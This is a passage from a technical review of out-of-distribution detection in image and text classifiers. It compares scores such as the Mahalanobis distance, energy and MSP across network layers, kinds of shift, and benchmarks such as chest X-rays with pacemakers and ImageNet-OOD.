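$$\text{NECO}(h) = \frac{\lVert Ph\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

A high value of this ratio indicates a familiar input, so one minus the ratio is an anomaly score. Suppose *P* keeps the first two of three coordinates. A familiar activation of (3, 4, 0) has a ratio of 5/5 = 1 and an anomaly score of 0. An activation of (0.3, 0.4, 1.2) has a ratio of 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38, and an anomaly score of 0.62.

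The NECO paper's theorem states that the OOD mean has a ratio of zero if it is perpendicular to all the class means. The proof relies on a lemma that projection keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular, which is false in general. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both become 1 when projected onto the first axis. The theorem's conclusion still holds without the lemma if the leading directions span the same space as the class means, because a vector perpendicular to all the class means has no component in that space. But in the triangle example, each OOD image above a corner has a ratio of 0.995, so NECO would accept it.

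On five OOD datasets, with a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet, NECO averaged an AUROC of 94% and an FPR95 of 28%, compared with 93% and 31% for the Mahalanobis distance. This version of NECO multiplied the ratio by the largest logit. The ratio alone reached 92% and 34%, slightly worse than the Mahalanobis distance, so the advantage on this network did not come from the geometry of collapse alone. Ben Ammar and colleagues also chose the number of directions separately for each OOD dataset, for example 140 for one and 490 for another, which is impossible for a deployed detector because its future anomalies are unknown. They report, however, that performance is fairly stable once the number is large enough.

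Other scores use different parts of the same geometry. MahaVar measures how much an input's Mahalanobis distances to the class means vary. If three class means are equally spaced at distance 1 from the centre, an input at one of the means has squared Euclidean distances of 0, 3 and 3, with variance 2, while an input at the centre has 1, 1 and 1, with variance 0. *BootOOD* (2025) uses the fact that activation vectors in collapsed classes tend to have similar lengths, so an unusual length can help identify an out-of-distribution input.

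*NECO* includes a test of covariate shift, using images from ImageNet's own classes. At the penultimate layer of the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance separated corrupted images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 71%, and artistic renditions with 87%. For near-OOD classes it averaged 90%. With another transformer, SwinV2, it reached 85% on the renditions but only 74% on near-OOD classes. The paper's own score, also called NECO, produced a similar pattern. Collapse evidently did not absorb these changes of style into the class points. But the figures come from one network of each kind, measured after training, so they do not show whether further collapse would make the changes easier or harder to detect. Finding out would require measuring the displacement and the class spread in the same network at several stages of training.

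## Experiments that measure detection layer by layer

Researchers can compute an anomaly score at every layer of a trained network and plot AUROC against depth, which is easier than following the network through training. Anthony and Kamnitsas did this in 2023 with the Mahalanobis distance on chest X-rays, as did Guglielmo and Masana in 2025 with an energy score on small photographs. In both studies, scores from layers near the output were often not the best. The results give less support to the idea that early layers detect changes in appearance while late layers detect new classes.

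### Squares and rings on chest X-rays

Anthony and Kamnitsas trained a ResNet-18 to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung. They held out a tenth of the X-rays and pasted a shape at a random position on each one to make the OOD set. The ordinary and OOD images therefore show the same patients with the same diagnoses and differ only in the shape, a level of control that few tests in this field match.

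They measured the distance after every module, meaning each operation, such as a convolution, a batch normalisation or a ReLU. Grey squares were easier to detect in earlier layers, and detection was poor at the last hidden layer, where many papers measure the distance. Detection of white rings peaked at a different depth from detection of grey squares.

AUROC was generally higher after a ReLU than after the convolution and batch normalisation just before it. Part of the reason is that batch normalisation only rescales and shifts each channel, so it can't change the Mahalanobis distance of the pooled vector. A ReLU can change that distance because it makes a channel's mean depend on the spread of its responses, as it did for the filter (−1, 1).

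In 2018, Lee, Lee and colleagues proposed a weighted sum of layer distances, with weights chosen using examples of OOD data. On the squares and rings, the best weights for one shape made detection of the other worse.

### Pacemakers and unseen sex

Grey squares don't appear on real chest X-rays, so Anthony and Kamnitsas also built two realistic tests. They hand-labelled half of the frontal X-rays in CheXpert, a public collection, to record which ones showed a pacemaker or another support device. In the first test, they trained networks to recognise pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on X-rays without devices, then showed them X-rays with pacemakers. In the second, they trained on X-rays of men and tested on X-rays of women, with no devices in either group. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five splits of the data.

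| Score | Pacemaker, ResNet-18 | Unseen sex, ResNet-18 | Pacemaker, VGG16 | Unseen sex, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.4% | 57.0% | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| Distance at the last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| Distance at the best module | 75.1% | 72.2% | 76.4% | 76.3% |
| Equal sum over layers | 64.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Equal sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% |

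At the last hidden layer, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than MSP. Someone who measured it only there could reasonably have concluded that it doesn't work on chest X-rays. The third row is an upper bound, because choosing the best module required the OOD images. The last two rows, which don't depend on that choice, show that leaving the last hidden layer out of the sum added 6 or 7 points in ResNet-18.

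In ResNet-18, module 51 was best for detecting pacemakers and module 44 was best for detecting unseen sex. In VGG16 the order was reversed, with module 40 best for pacemakers and module 43 best for unseen sex. Which of the two shifts is best detected at a deeper module therefore depends on the network.

Both tests involve covariate shifts by the label criterion, but neither fits the usual categories well. A pacemaker is a compact new object in one part of the image, whereas blur or a new scanner affects every pixel. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven factors behind shifts in medical images. It places implants and patients' sex under "cohort", a change in who the patients are, separate from image quality and the class of the target.

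Pacemakers were most detectable in the deepest quarter of ResNet-18, though not at its very end, so covariate shifts don't always peak early. Recognising a pacemaker probably takes units that respond to larger shapes than a first-layer filter can cover. These results are a good reason to distrust the last hidden layer, but they don't show that early layers are better.

### One detector for each part of the network

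Since no module was best for both tests, Anthony and Kamnitsas proposed running several detectors at once. They divide the network into parts, called branches, at the points where it reduces the grid of positions. ResNet-18 and VGG16 each have four. Within branch *b*, they standardise the distance at each module *l* and add up the results:

$$D_b(x) = \sum_{l \in b} \frac{D_l(x) - m_l}{s_l}$$

where $m_l$ and $s_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of that module's distances on the training images.

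Standardising matters because distances grow with the number of channels. If the activations were Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance over *d* channels would average *d*, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. That gives 64 ± 11 for a layer of 64 channels and 512 ± 32 for a layer of 512. An X-ray with squared distances of 98 in the narrow layer and 544 in the wide one would be 34 and 32 above average, so a raw sum would weight the two deviations almost equally. Dividing by the standard deviations gives about 3 and 1, so the narrow layer contributes more to the standardised sum.

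For pacemakers, the four branches of ResNet-18 reached AUROCs of 62%, 66%, 70% and 76%, from shallowest to deepest. The deepest branch did slightly better than the best single module. For unseen sex, the third branch was best, at 71%. In VGG16, the deepest branch was best for both.

The combined system raises an alarm if any of the four detectors does, so false alarms are more frequent. If each threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images, four independent detectors would all accept only $0.95^4$, or 81%, of them. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, each detector would have to accept about 98.7%. Real branches share much of their information, so their alarms would overlap and the increase in false alarms would be smaller.

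Anthony and Kamnitsas searched a grid of thresholds for the combination that worked best on two shifts, images with pacemakers and images of patients whose sex was not seen in training. They then reported results on the same two shifts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of ordinary images accepted and the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) images flagged. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

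| Detector | Both shifts | Unseen sex | Pacemakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum, without the last hidden layer | 67.6% | 64.6% | 70.4% |
| Sum with optimised weights | 68.1% | 64.9% | 70.9% |
| Four branches, ReLU modules only | 71.4% | 67.3% | 75.2% |

They describe the last row as a theoretically attainable upper bound, which is fair because a hospital would have to choose four thresholds without knowing which shifts to expect. Still, the comparison suggests that adding the layers' distances into one number loses information, since even optimised weights improved the sum by only half a point.

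### Energy at every layer of a photograph classifier

Guglielmo and Masana replaced the logits in the energy formula with the activations $a_l^i$ of a hidden layer *l*, which gives $E_l(x) = -\log\sum_i e^{a_l^i(x)}$. They computed this score at every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using six other datasets as new classes and CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of corruption as covariate shift. Several layers throughout the network detected the corrupted photographs better than the output did, and the initial layers did well. For new classes, the best layers were later on average. This is the clearest published case of the expected pattern in a single network, but it comes from averages over corruptions and datasets, and the results vary widely within each group.

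| Corruption | AUROC, output energy | AUROC, best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 84.4% | 99.7% |
| Contrast | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| Colour saturation | 57.5% | 91.0% |
| Glass blur | 85.8% | 88.5% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 83.0% |

Brightness was the hardest of the 19 corruptions to detect, even for the best hidden layer. This is consistent with the arithmetic of the first layer, where added brightness doesn't change the output of filters whose weights sum to zero. Ordinary photographs also vary in brightness, which may make this shift harder to detect.

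The right-hand column relies on an oracle, because Guglielmo and Masana picked the layer that had worked best on each test, as well as the direction of the score. Some hidden layers gave OOD images lower energy than ordinary ones, the opposite of what happens at the output. In those cases the researchers reversed the score, so that an AUROC of 10% became 90%.

Little of the oracle's advantage is due to chance. With 10,000 images on each side, the AUROC of a useless layer would typically differ from 50% by about 0.4 points, and picking the best of several dozen such layers would add about one point. The oracle's advantage is hard to achieve in practice because a deployed detector has to use a layer and a direction chosen before the unusual images arrive.

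The direction is a problem because energy measures how large the activations are, not how far they are from the training data. In a layer with three activations, the points (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) both have an energy of −5.01, although they are 7.1 apart. If every training image activates the first channel, the second point is highly abnormal, but its energy is the same as the first point's.

Large activations at the output are strong evidence for some class, but in the first layer they can just reflect strong edges. Halving an image's contrast shrinks the first layer's responses and raises the energy, whereas noise tends to enlarge the strongest responses and lower it. A rule that flags high energy would then flag the low-contrast images and rank the noisy ones as especially normal. A Mahalanobis distance doesn't require choosing between flagging unusually large and unusually small responses,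 because it squares each deviation. Guglielmo and Masana's curves therefore show that hidden layers respond to these changes, but not how well a distance would detect them.

To avoid using the oracle, they collected the energies of all layers into one vector per image and measured how unusual this vector was. They tried the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest neighbours, and the reconstruction error of a small autoencoder. They call this aggregated method Ag-EBO.

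| Score | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Output energy | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| Best hidden layer (oracle) | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| Ag-EBO, Mahalanobis | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| Ag-EBO, nearest neighbours | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| Ag-EBO, autoencoder | 81.8% | 86.2% |

None of the three versions matched the ordinary output energy on average. The Mahalanobis version beat it on handwritten digits (99% against 94%), house numbers (94% against 92%) and textures (93% against 89%), but scored only 64% against 89% on scenes. The paper's text attributes these wins to the nearest-neighbour version, but its table lists them under the Mahalanobis version. Digits and textures look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, so their activations may differ in overall size at many layers. For subtler differences, one number per layer probably discards too much, since it doesn't record which channels responded.

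Guglielmo and Masana also trained a network to lower the energy of every convolutional layer for CIFAR-10 images and raise it for ImageNet photographs. The AUROC on far-OOD classes rose to 98%, compared with 90% for the oracle on a normally trained network, but classification accuracy fell from 82% to 78%. Results on corruptions were erratic. For Gaussian blur, the retrained network reached only 76%, compared with 90% for the ordinary output energy. Training hidden layers to detect unfamiliar photographs evidently did not make them sensitive to every change in appearance.

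They repeated the comparison on EfficientNet-B7 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using four training sets and new classes only. Counting ResNets as well, the best hidden layer beat the output in 10 of 12 far-OOD comparisons but in only 6 of 12 near-OOD ones. In the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the best hidden layer scored 96% on far-OOD classes, compared with 94% for the output, but only 79% on near-OOD classes, where the output scored 91%. On full ImageNet, however, the transformer's best hidden layer beat the output on both groups, scoring 74% against 63% on near-OOD classes.

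### How width and pooling shape the curves

A curve of AUROC against depth compares layers of different sizes. After pooling, ResNet-18 has 64 channels at the start and 512 at the end. Suppose a shift moves the activations by six standard deviations along a single direction and so adds 36 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the activations are Gaussian, this gives an AUROC of about 96% in a layer of 64 channels but only about 78% in a layer of 512, because the distances of unshifted inputs vary more when they sum over more channels. AUROC can therefore fall with depth even if the shift is just as strong in the late layers.

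This strengthens the pacemaker result as evidence for late layers. Detection in ResNet-18 improved from each branch to the next even though the layers became wider, so the displacement must have grown more than enough to offset the added width.

Pooling dilutes small objects most in the early layers. In the last convolutional layer, each unit's window covers much of the image, so a small object can affect many of the 49 positions. Noise or a new scanner changes every position at every depth, so averaging doesn't dilute the change. Pacemaker detection may therefore have peaked in the late layers partly because pooling hid pacemakers in the early ones. By the data-processing inequality, the early activations before pooling contain at least as much information about the pacemaker as the late ones.

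Detectors that score each position separately avoid most of this dilution. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses layers of DINOv2, a 24-layer transformer, to detect unexpected objects on roads pixel by pixel. Layers 16 and 21 worked best, while layers 1, 6 and 12 and the final layer did worse. Like the pacemakers, these objects were easiest to detect late in the network but before its end, even though this detector does not average over the image. Dilution is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although this detector learns a likelihood ratio instead of measuring a distance.

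### Crossing the type of shift with depth

A direct test of the division would take one network and one score, and measure both types of shift at each depth. The closest to this on a vision transformer is the work of Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and attached a sparse autoencoder to each of several layers. This is a small network that re-describes the layer's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any image. An image counts as unusual if its features point in a different direction from the average features of the class that the classifier predicts. For four datasets, they plotted AUROC layer by layer:

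| | Best at the final layer | Best at an earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| **New classes** | NINCO | Textures |
| **Training classes, new appearance** | ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | ImageNet-C (corruptions) |

Each type of shift has a dataset in each column. The datasets within a column may share the scale of the change. Textures and corruptions alter fine local patterns, which early layers measure. Renditions can change an object's parts and proportions, and NINCO's classes differ from the training classes mainly in what the object is. The experiment did not test this explanation and the table has only four datasets, but the explanation fits the results better than the division into covariate and semantic shift does.

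Plots of the same network agreed with this result for corrupted images, which formed clusters away from ordinary ones in layers 4 and 7 and largely overlapped with them in the last layer. Karmacharya and colleagues caution that a mismatch in a late layer may only be the effect of a difference that arose earlier, which applies to every curve of this kind.

Adding intermediate layers improved detection with the nearest-neighbour distance for both types of shift, whether the distance used raw activations or sparse features. In some cases, it made detection with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance worse.

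The same dependence on the score is even sharper in brain scans. In *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023) took networks that outline brain tumours in MRI scans and tested them on 20 kinds of OOD data, almost 7,800 scans in all. Three of their detectors used a single layer. One measured the Mahalanobis distance at the end of the encoder, which is the middle of this kind of network. The other two, Prototypes and Spectrum, used the penultimate layer. Prototypes compared average activations within each region the network had outlined, and Spectrum compared the singular values of the activations, which summarise how the channels vary together.

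| Detector | Layer | AUROC, altered images | AUROC, unseen diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | End of encoder | 89% | 28% |
| Prototypes | Penultimate | 70% | 86% |
| Spectrum | Penultimate | 86% | 59% |

In the first two rows, the earlier layer is better for detecting changes in appearance and the later layer is better for disease, which is the expected pattern. But Spectrum and Prototypes use the same layer and have opposite strengths, so changing the score alone was enough to reverse which shift was easier to detect.

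An AUROC of 28% means that the Mahalanobis distance usually ranked scans with unseen diagnoses as more normal than ordinary test scans. For healthy brains, the AUROC was only 12%. Every training scan contained a tumour, and tumours vary in size and location, so a brain without one may well lie closer to the average than most brains with one. An anomaly score based only on large distances can't flag such a scan. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of diagnosis, since the scans with unseen diagnoses came from other data collections and probably differ in how they were acquired too.

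Both kinds of shift can occur together, as when a patient with an unseen disease has an X-ray on the new scanner. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, simulated this by applying the same corruption to CIFAR-100 photographs and to pictures of scenes, which served as the new classes. At each layer, their score compares an image's distances to two running averages, one for images that appear familiar and one for images that appear new. Gaussian noise made the familiar and new images harder to separate in the high layers, while defocus blur did so in the low layers. The best depth for recognising a new class can thus depend on the corruption that accompanies it, although these plots cover only three batches of images.

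The layers whose distances are most useful vary just as much across whole benchmarks. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, fitted weights for the Mahalanobis distances of a ResNet's four blocks, using one OOD dataset at a time. The weights were higher for shallow layers on some shifts in tissue slides, for intermediate layers on endoscopy videos and for deeper layers on ImageNet. These weights don't directly measure each layer's own AUROC, because a good layer can get a low weight if another layer duplicates its information. Still, the same network got different weights for two near-OOD datasets, NINCO and SSB-hard. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that intermediate layers of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, improved detection on these same two datasets.

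Some of the 2026 work on transformers measures classification instead of detection. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes throughout pretrained vision transformers and concluded that deeper layers lose accuracy mainly because the new data differ from the pretraining data. The best place to attach a probe within a block depended on the size of that difference. It was inside the feedforward network, which processes each image patch separately, when the difference was large, and at the normalised output of self-attention, which exchanges information between patches, when it was small. As with the ReLUs in the X-ray networks, a plot with one point per block would not show this variation.

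## How late-layer detectors respond to harmless changes of style

If late layers discard nuisances, a distance measured there should be small for a charcoal sketch of a familiar animal, such as a dog, and large for a photograph of an unfamiliar one, such as an okapi. Some plots of activations are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the largest activation at the end of each residual block. Images from the other six classes produced values similar to those of the training classes in the early blocks and diverged only in later ones. Images of house numbers produced very different values in the early blocks, but the difference shrank in later blocks.

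However, the largest activation is only one number per image, and house numbers are both an unseen class and an unfamiliar kind of picture. A proper test of the claim needs unseen classes in a familiar style and known classes in an unfamiliar style.

### New classes that look like ImageNet

Yang and colleagues built the ImageNet-OOD dataset to supply the unseen classes. Its 31,807 images cover 637 classes and all come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 training classes. Both sets of images were therefore collected the same way, which limits covariate shift between them.

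To choose the classes, the researchers first dropped all living things, because WordNet does not record every overlap among them. For example, cattle are a training class and are herbivores, but WordNet does not list them under "herbivore". The researchers then spent 20 hours picking classes that a person could tell apart from the training classes, and another six hours removing mislabelled images. The remaining classes are mostly things like fried eggs and capacitors, so the dataset can't be used to test how well a detector recognises animals such as the okapi.

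They used three existing datasets for known classes in a changed style: ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs), ImageNet-R (renditions such as paintings, origami and tattoos) and ImageNet-Sketch (50,000 sketches covering all the training classes). They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives average AUROCs for detecting the ImageNet-OOD images, with a different set of images counted as ID in each column. The ViM score combines energy with the part of the penultimate activations that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

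| Score | Ordinary photographs as ID | Corrupted photographs as ID | Renditions as ID | Sketches as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually ranks the two groups the wrong way round. The nearest-neighbour distance gives a random photograph of an unseen class a higher anomaly score than a random sketch of a known class in only 26 of 100 such pairs. The sketch scores higher in the other 74, so the ranking mostly follows style.

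Both distances in the table ranked sketches as more unusual than new classes more often than MSP did, even though they use the penultimate layer, where distances should respond least to style according to the argument from invariance.

Some of this gap arises because the two distances are weak at detecting new classes. Even against ordinary photographs, the Mahalanobis distance reached only 65% and the neighbour distance 59%, so a moderate response to style was enough to push them below 50%. Energy and ViM are fairer to compare with MSP because all three did equally well against ordinary photographs. When renditions counted as ID, energy fell 9 points below MSP and ViM 12 points below it.

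ImageNet-OOD also shows how much detectors can gain from a change of image source. On OpenImage-O, a set of unseen classes from another image collection, ViM beat MSP by 4.3 points. On ImageNet-OOD that lead disappeared, and none of the nine detectors beat MSP by more than a point. Yang and colleagues examined the images on which ViM and MSP disagreed most and found that ViM tended to flag pictures that resembled textures, which were more common in OpenImage-O.

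### Are the flagged images ones the network gets wrong?

A network misclassifies many sketches, and rejecting those would be useful. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only images that the network classified correctly. They set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images, then measured how many correctly classified images it also rejected.

| Score | Ordinary photographs rejected | Corrupted photographs rejected | Renditions rejected |
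|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18% | 54% | 42% |
| Energy | 19% | 67% | 61% |
| ViM | 22% | 85% | 69% |
| Mahalanobis | 59% | 92% | 80% |
| Nearest neighbours | 58% | 92% | 83% |

Misclassification does not fully explain why the energy detector rejects renditions. At a threshold where it rejected about one in five ordinary photographs, it also rejected three in five of the renditions that the network classified correctly. The changes in style raised the anomaly scores of these images without causing the network to misclassify them.

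Another possible explanation is that the renditions were further from the training data than the new classes were. To check this, the researchers measured each image's distance to the closest ImageNet image, using a separate network trained without labels on photographs from outside ImageNet. For each dataset, they grouped the images into 100 subsets by this distance and fitted a line relating AUROC to distance. For energy, the 95% confidence interval for the line's intercept was about 85% to 87% for renditions and 76% to 78% for new classes. For MSP, the two intervals overlapped.

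This suggests that energy responds more to a change of style than to a change of class of the same size. However, the measured size of a change depends on the network used to compute the distances. If that network responded only weakly to style, a rendition and a new class at equal distance could differ greatly in how much their pixels had changed.

### A zoomed ostrich and networks without training

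Late-layer detectors can respond to milder changes than turning a photograph into a sketch. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with nearly 100% confidence. The prediction stayed the same, with 98% confidence. The table shows the share of ImageNet-OOD images that each detector ranked as more unusual than the ostrich.

| Score | Before the zoom | After the zoom |
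|---|---|---|
| MSP | over 99% | 95.3% |
| Energy | over 99% | 83.7% |
| ViM | over 99% | 61.6% |
| ReAct | over 99% | 61.4% |

ReAct caps unusually large penultimate activations before computing a score from the logits. Zooming a single photograph changed three of the four scores substantially but hardly affected the classification. This is striking because ImageNet training normally includes random crops at different scales, which are similar to a zoom. One photograph can't show how common such drops in score are.

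Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s with random weights. The detectors scored heavily blurred photographs as more unusual than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs and artistic renditions as less unusual. On ImageNet-OOD, they performed at chance. Results were mostly the same with other convolutional designs.

Late-layer detectors may respond to harmless changes of style because these changes alter the size of the early filters' responses. Blur tends to shrink the responses by removing fine contrast, and noise tends to enlarge them by adding it. In a network with ReLUs and no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number. Suppose an ordinary image gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, for a top probability of 67%. Halving the logits lowers the top probability to 51%, and doubling them raises it to 87%. MSP would flag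 the blurred image and accept the noisy one, even though the weights contain no information about any class.

Yang and colleagues treat this as a failed sanity check because an untrained network has not learned what is in-distribution. Their reasoning is convincing for MSP and energy, which use only the network's output, but less so for distances, because means or stored points computed from training images describe those images even when the weights are random. A Mahalanobis distance that detected blur using such a network would be working as intended.

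Random filters separate ImageNet-OOD's new classes from ordinary photographs no better than chance, so the two sets probably have similar low-level statistics, as the dataset's designers intended. If so, any separation achieved by a trained network's detectors must come mostly from features learned in training.

### Grading the class and the style separately

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) seems to contradict these results, since it found that most detectors depend mainly on semantic shift. Long and colleagues argue that there is no exact point at which an image stops belonging to a known class, just as in the Sorites paradox there is no exact point at which a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed. They therefore graded images instead of sorting them into two groups.

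They graded 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K using CLIP, the model trained on images and captions. A learned matrix rotates each CLIP feature vector so that half of its coordinates describe the class and the other half the style. They trained the matrix on short texts, which are easy to edit. Take "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a ship". For the class half, training minimises

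$$L_{\text{class}} = d(\text{dog photo},\ \text{dog sketch}) - d(\text{dog photo},\ \text{ship photo}) + \alpha$$

where *d* is a distance between the class halves and α is a fixed margin. Lowering this loss brings the two dogs together and moves the ship away. For the style half, the two distances swap places. CLIP puts images and matching captions near each other, so the same matrix can split the features of an image.

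Each image then received a class level and a style level, both from 1 to 8, based on its distance to nearby ImageNet images in the corresponding half of the vector. The split separates class from style well but not completely. CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly using only the class half, compared with 70.1% using the full vector. Using only the style half, it classified 7.3% correctly, whereas random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

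Long and colleagues ran eight detectors on a ResNet-50, treating the graded images as OOD and ordinary ImageNet photographs as ID. They measured how much AUROC changed with each additional level. Because ImageNet-21K contains few styles, they repeated the experiment with 320,000 images from an image generator, using 51 styles such as watercolour and papercut.

| Score | Per class level, ImageNet-21K | Per style level, ImageNet-21K | Per class level, generated | Per style level, generated |
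|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 points | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |

On ImageNet-21K, most detectors did best when the semantic shift was large and the covariate shift, the change of style, was small. MSP gained about 39 points over the seven steps from the lowest class level to the highest. On the generated images, however, a greater change of style improved detection with either distance. For the Mahalanobis distance, a step in style had slightly more effect than a step in class.

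Long and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from the size of the style changes. ImageNet-21K looks much like ImageNet, and its mild variations may disturb the features that would reveal a new class without being unusual enough to be flagged themselves. A papercut is so unlike the training photographs that its style alone raises the score. A network can also respond to traces of the generator in generated images, which the paper gives as the reason detection was better on them at low class levels than on real photographs.

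Differences in grading explain the rest of the apparent conflict with ImageNet-OOD. Suppose an ordinary photograph of a known class has an anomaly score of 10, a new class adds 5 and a drastic new style adds 8. In the Sorites benchmark, every graded image counts as OOD, so changing the style of a new-class image raises its score from 15 to 23, further from the ordinary 10, and AUROC goes up. When sketches count as ID, the detector should score a photograph of a new class above a sketch of a known class, but it gives the photograph 15 and the sketch 18, so AUROC falls below 50%.

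### Mixing ordinary and restyled images

A deployed classifier would receive both ordinary and restyled images of known classes. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on such a mixture, which they call the full-spectrum setting. They kept the same OOD datasets but added three sets of covariate-shifted images to the ID group: 10,000 corrupted photographs, the renditions from ImageNet-R, and the later photographs of the same classes from ImageNet-V2. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, most detectors' AUROC on near-OOD classes fell by more than 10 points.

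| Score | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76% | 61% | 85% | 72% |
| SHE | 74% | 61% | 91% | 83% |
| GradNorm | 73% | 63% | 90% | 83% |

SHE compares an image's penultimate-layer activations with a stored pattern for each class, so it closely resembles a late-layer distance. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient.

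The full-spectrum figures understate the effect of the shift, because almost half of the ID images are still ordinary. The AUROC for a mixed ID group is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by size. Here 45,000 of the 95,000 ID images are ordinary photographs. For MSP on near-OOD classes, then,

$$\frac{45}{95}\times 76.0 + \frac{50}{95}\times x = 60.8$$

which gives *x* ≈ 47%. In other words, MSP was slightly worse than chance at separating new classes from covariate-shifted ID images. This almost matches its 48% for renditions and 46% for sketches in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, which used different new classes.

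MOS, which trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy of classes, had the smallest drop in AUROC, from 73% to 66%. By the same arithmetic, its AUROC on the covariate-shifted images alone was about 60%.

Augmentation during training also helped. AugMix, which trains on blends of altered copies of each photograph, raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC on near-OOD classes from 61% to 70%. It raised MSP's by only 2 points, and SHE's AUROC on far-OOD classes stayed at 83%. These results fit the argument that training on varied images makes late features less responsive to style, but the size of the benefit depended on the score used.

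### The score and the training set the balance

The experiments so far mostly compare images of new classes with restyled images of known classes. Wang and colleagues compared each kind of shift with ordinary photographs and treated both as shifts to detect. Their unseen classes come from ImageNet-21K and form an easy and a hard group. The table shows results for a ResNet-50, including a version that they trained with outlier exposure to be uncertain about pictures of places.

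| Training and score | Corruptions | Renditions | Unseen classes, easy | Unseen classes, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 65% | 81% | 80% | 75% |
| Ordinary training, largest logit | 68% | 87% | 80% | 75% |
| Outlier exposure, largest logit | 62% | 81% | 82% | 76% |

In the network with ordinary training, the largest logit was better at detecting known classes in an artistic style than at detecting new classes from either group. Corruptions were harder to detect than either group of new classes, so "covariate shift" covers changes that affect the end of the network very differently.

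The first two rows describe the same network. Replacing MSP with the largest logit added 6 points for renditions and nothing for unseen classes. Unlike MSP, the largest logit changes when a constant is added to every logit, and this extra information seems to concern style more than class. Outlier exposure then removed the 6-point gain and slightly improved the detection of unseen classes. Outlier exposure with a different collection of photographs also reduced the response to renditions, but it detected unseen classes less well than ordinary training did. These scores are computed from the network's output, so the figures may not hold for a penultimate-layer distance.

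Larger pretrained models have improved detection, but detectors that use them still respond to changes in appearance. Zhang and colleagues attached a linear classifier to DINOv2, which was pretrained on varied images without labels, and compared it with an ImageNet-trained transformer of the same size. DINOv2 did better in every OOD test, including the full-spectrum ones. CLIP, used without further training, did clearly better on far-OOD classes but had mixed results on near-OOD classes.

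Detectors still responded strongly to appearance in results from 2026. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, DINOv2 detected new classes from an unfamiliar domain far better than new classes from a familiar one. Karmacharya and colleagues found that renditions of known classes were easiest to detect at the final layer of the transformer they studied.

The evidence therefore supports the view that late layers respond to both semantic and covariate shift, in proportions that depend on how the network was trained and which detection score is used. For these networks, it contradicts the stronger claim that late layers are insensitive to nuisances.

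## Text models and the layers that register topic, style and new intents

A classifier that learned to tell good film reviews from bad ones may later receive restaurant reviews. The labels still apply, but the subject and the vocabulary have changed. Researchers who work on text call this kind of covariate shift a background shift. A semantic shift occurs when a banking assistant that learned to handle lost cards and transfers receives its first question about mortgages. (Developers call the assistant's classes intents.)

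### Why words mix topic, style and class

A text model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector $e_w$ for each token *w*. Leaving aside the information about position that most models add, the average of these vectors over a text of *T* tokens is

$$\bar e = \sum_w \frac{n_w}{T}\,e_w$$

where $n_w$ is the number of times *w* occurs. The average depends only on word counts, so "slow but never dull" and "dull but never slow" have the same one. Shuffling the squares of the dog photograph left the first-layer statistics almost unchanged for a similar reason.

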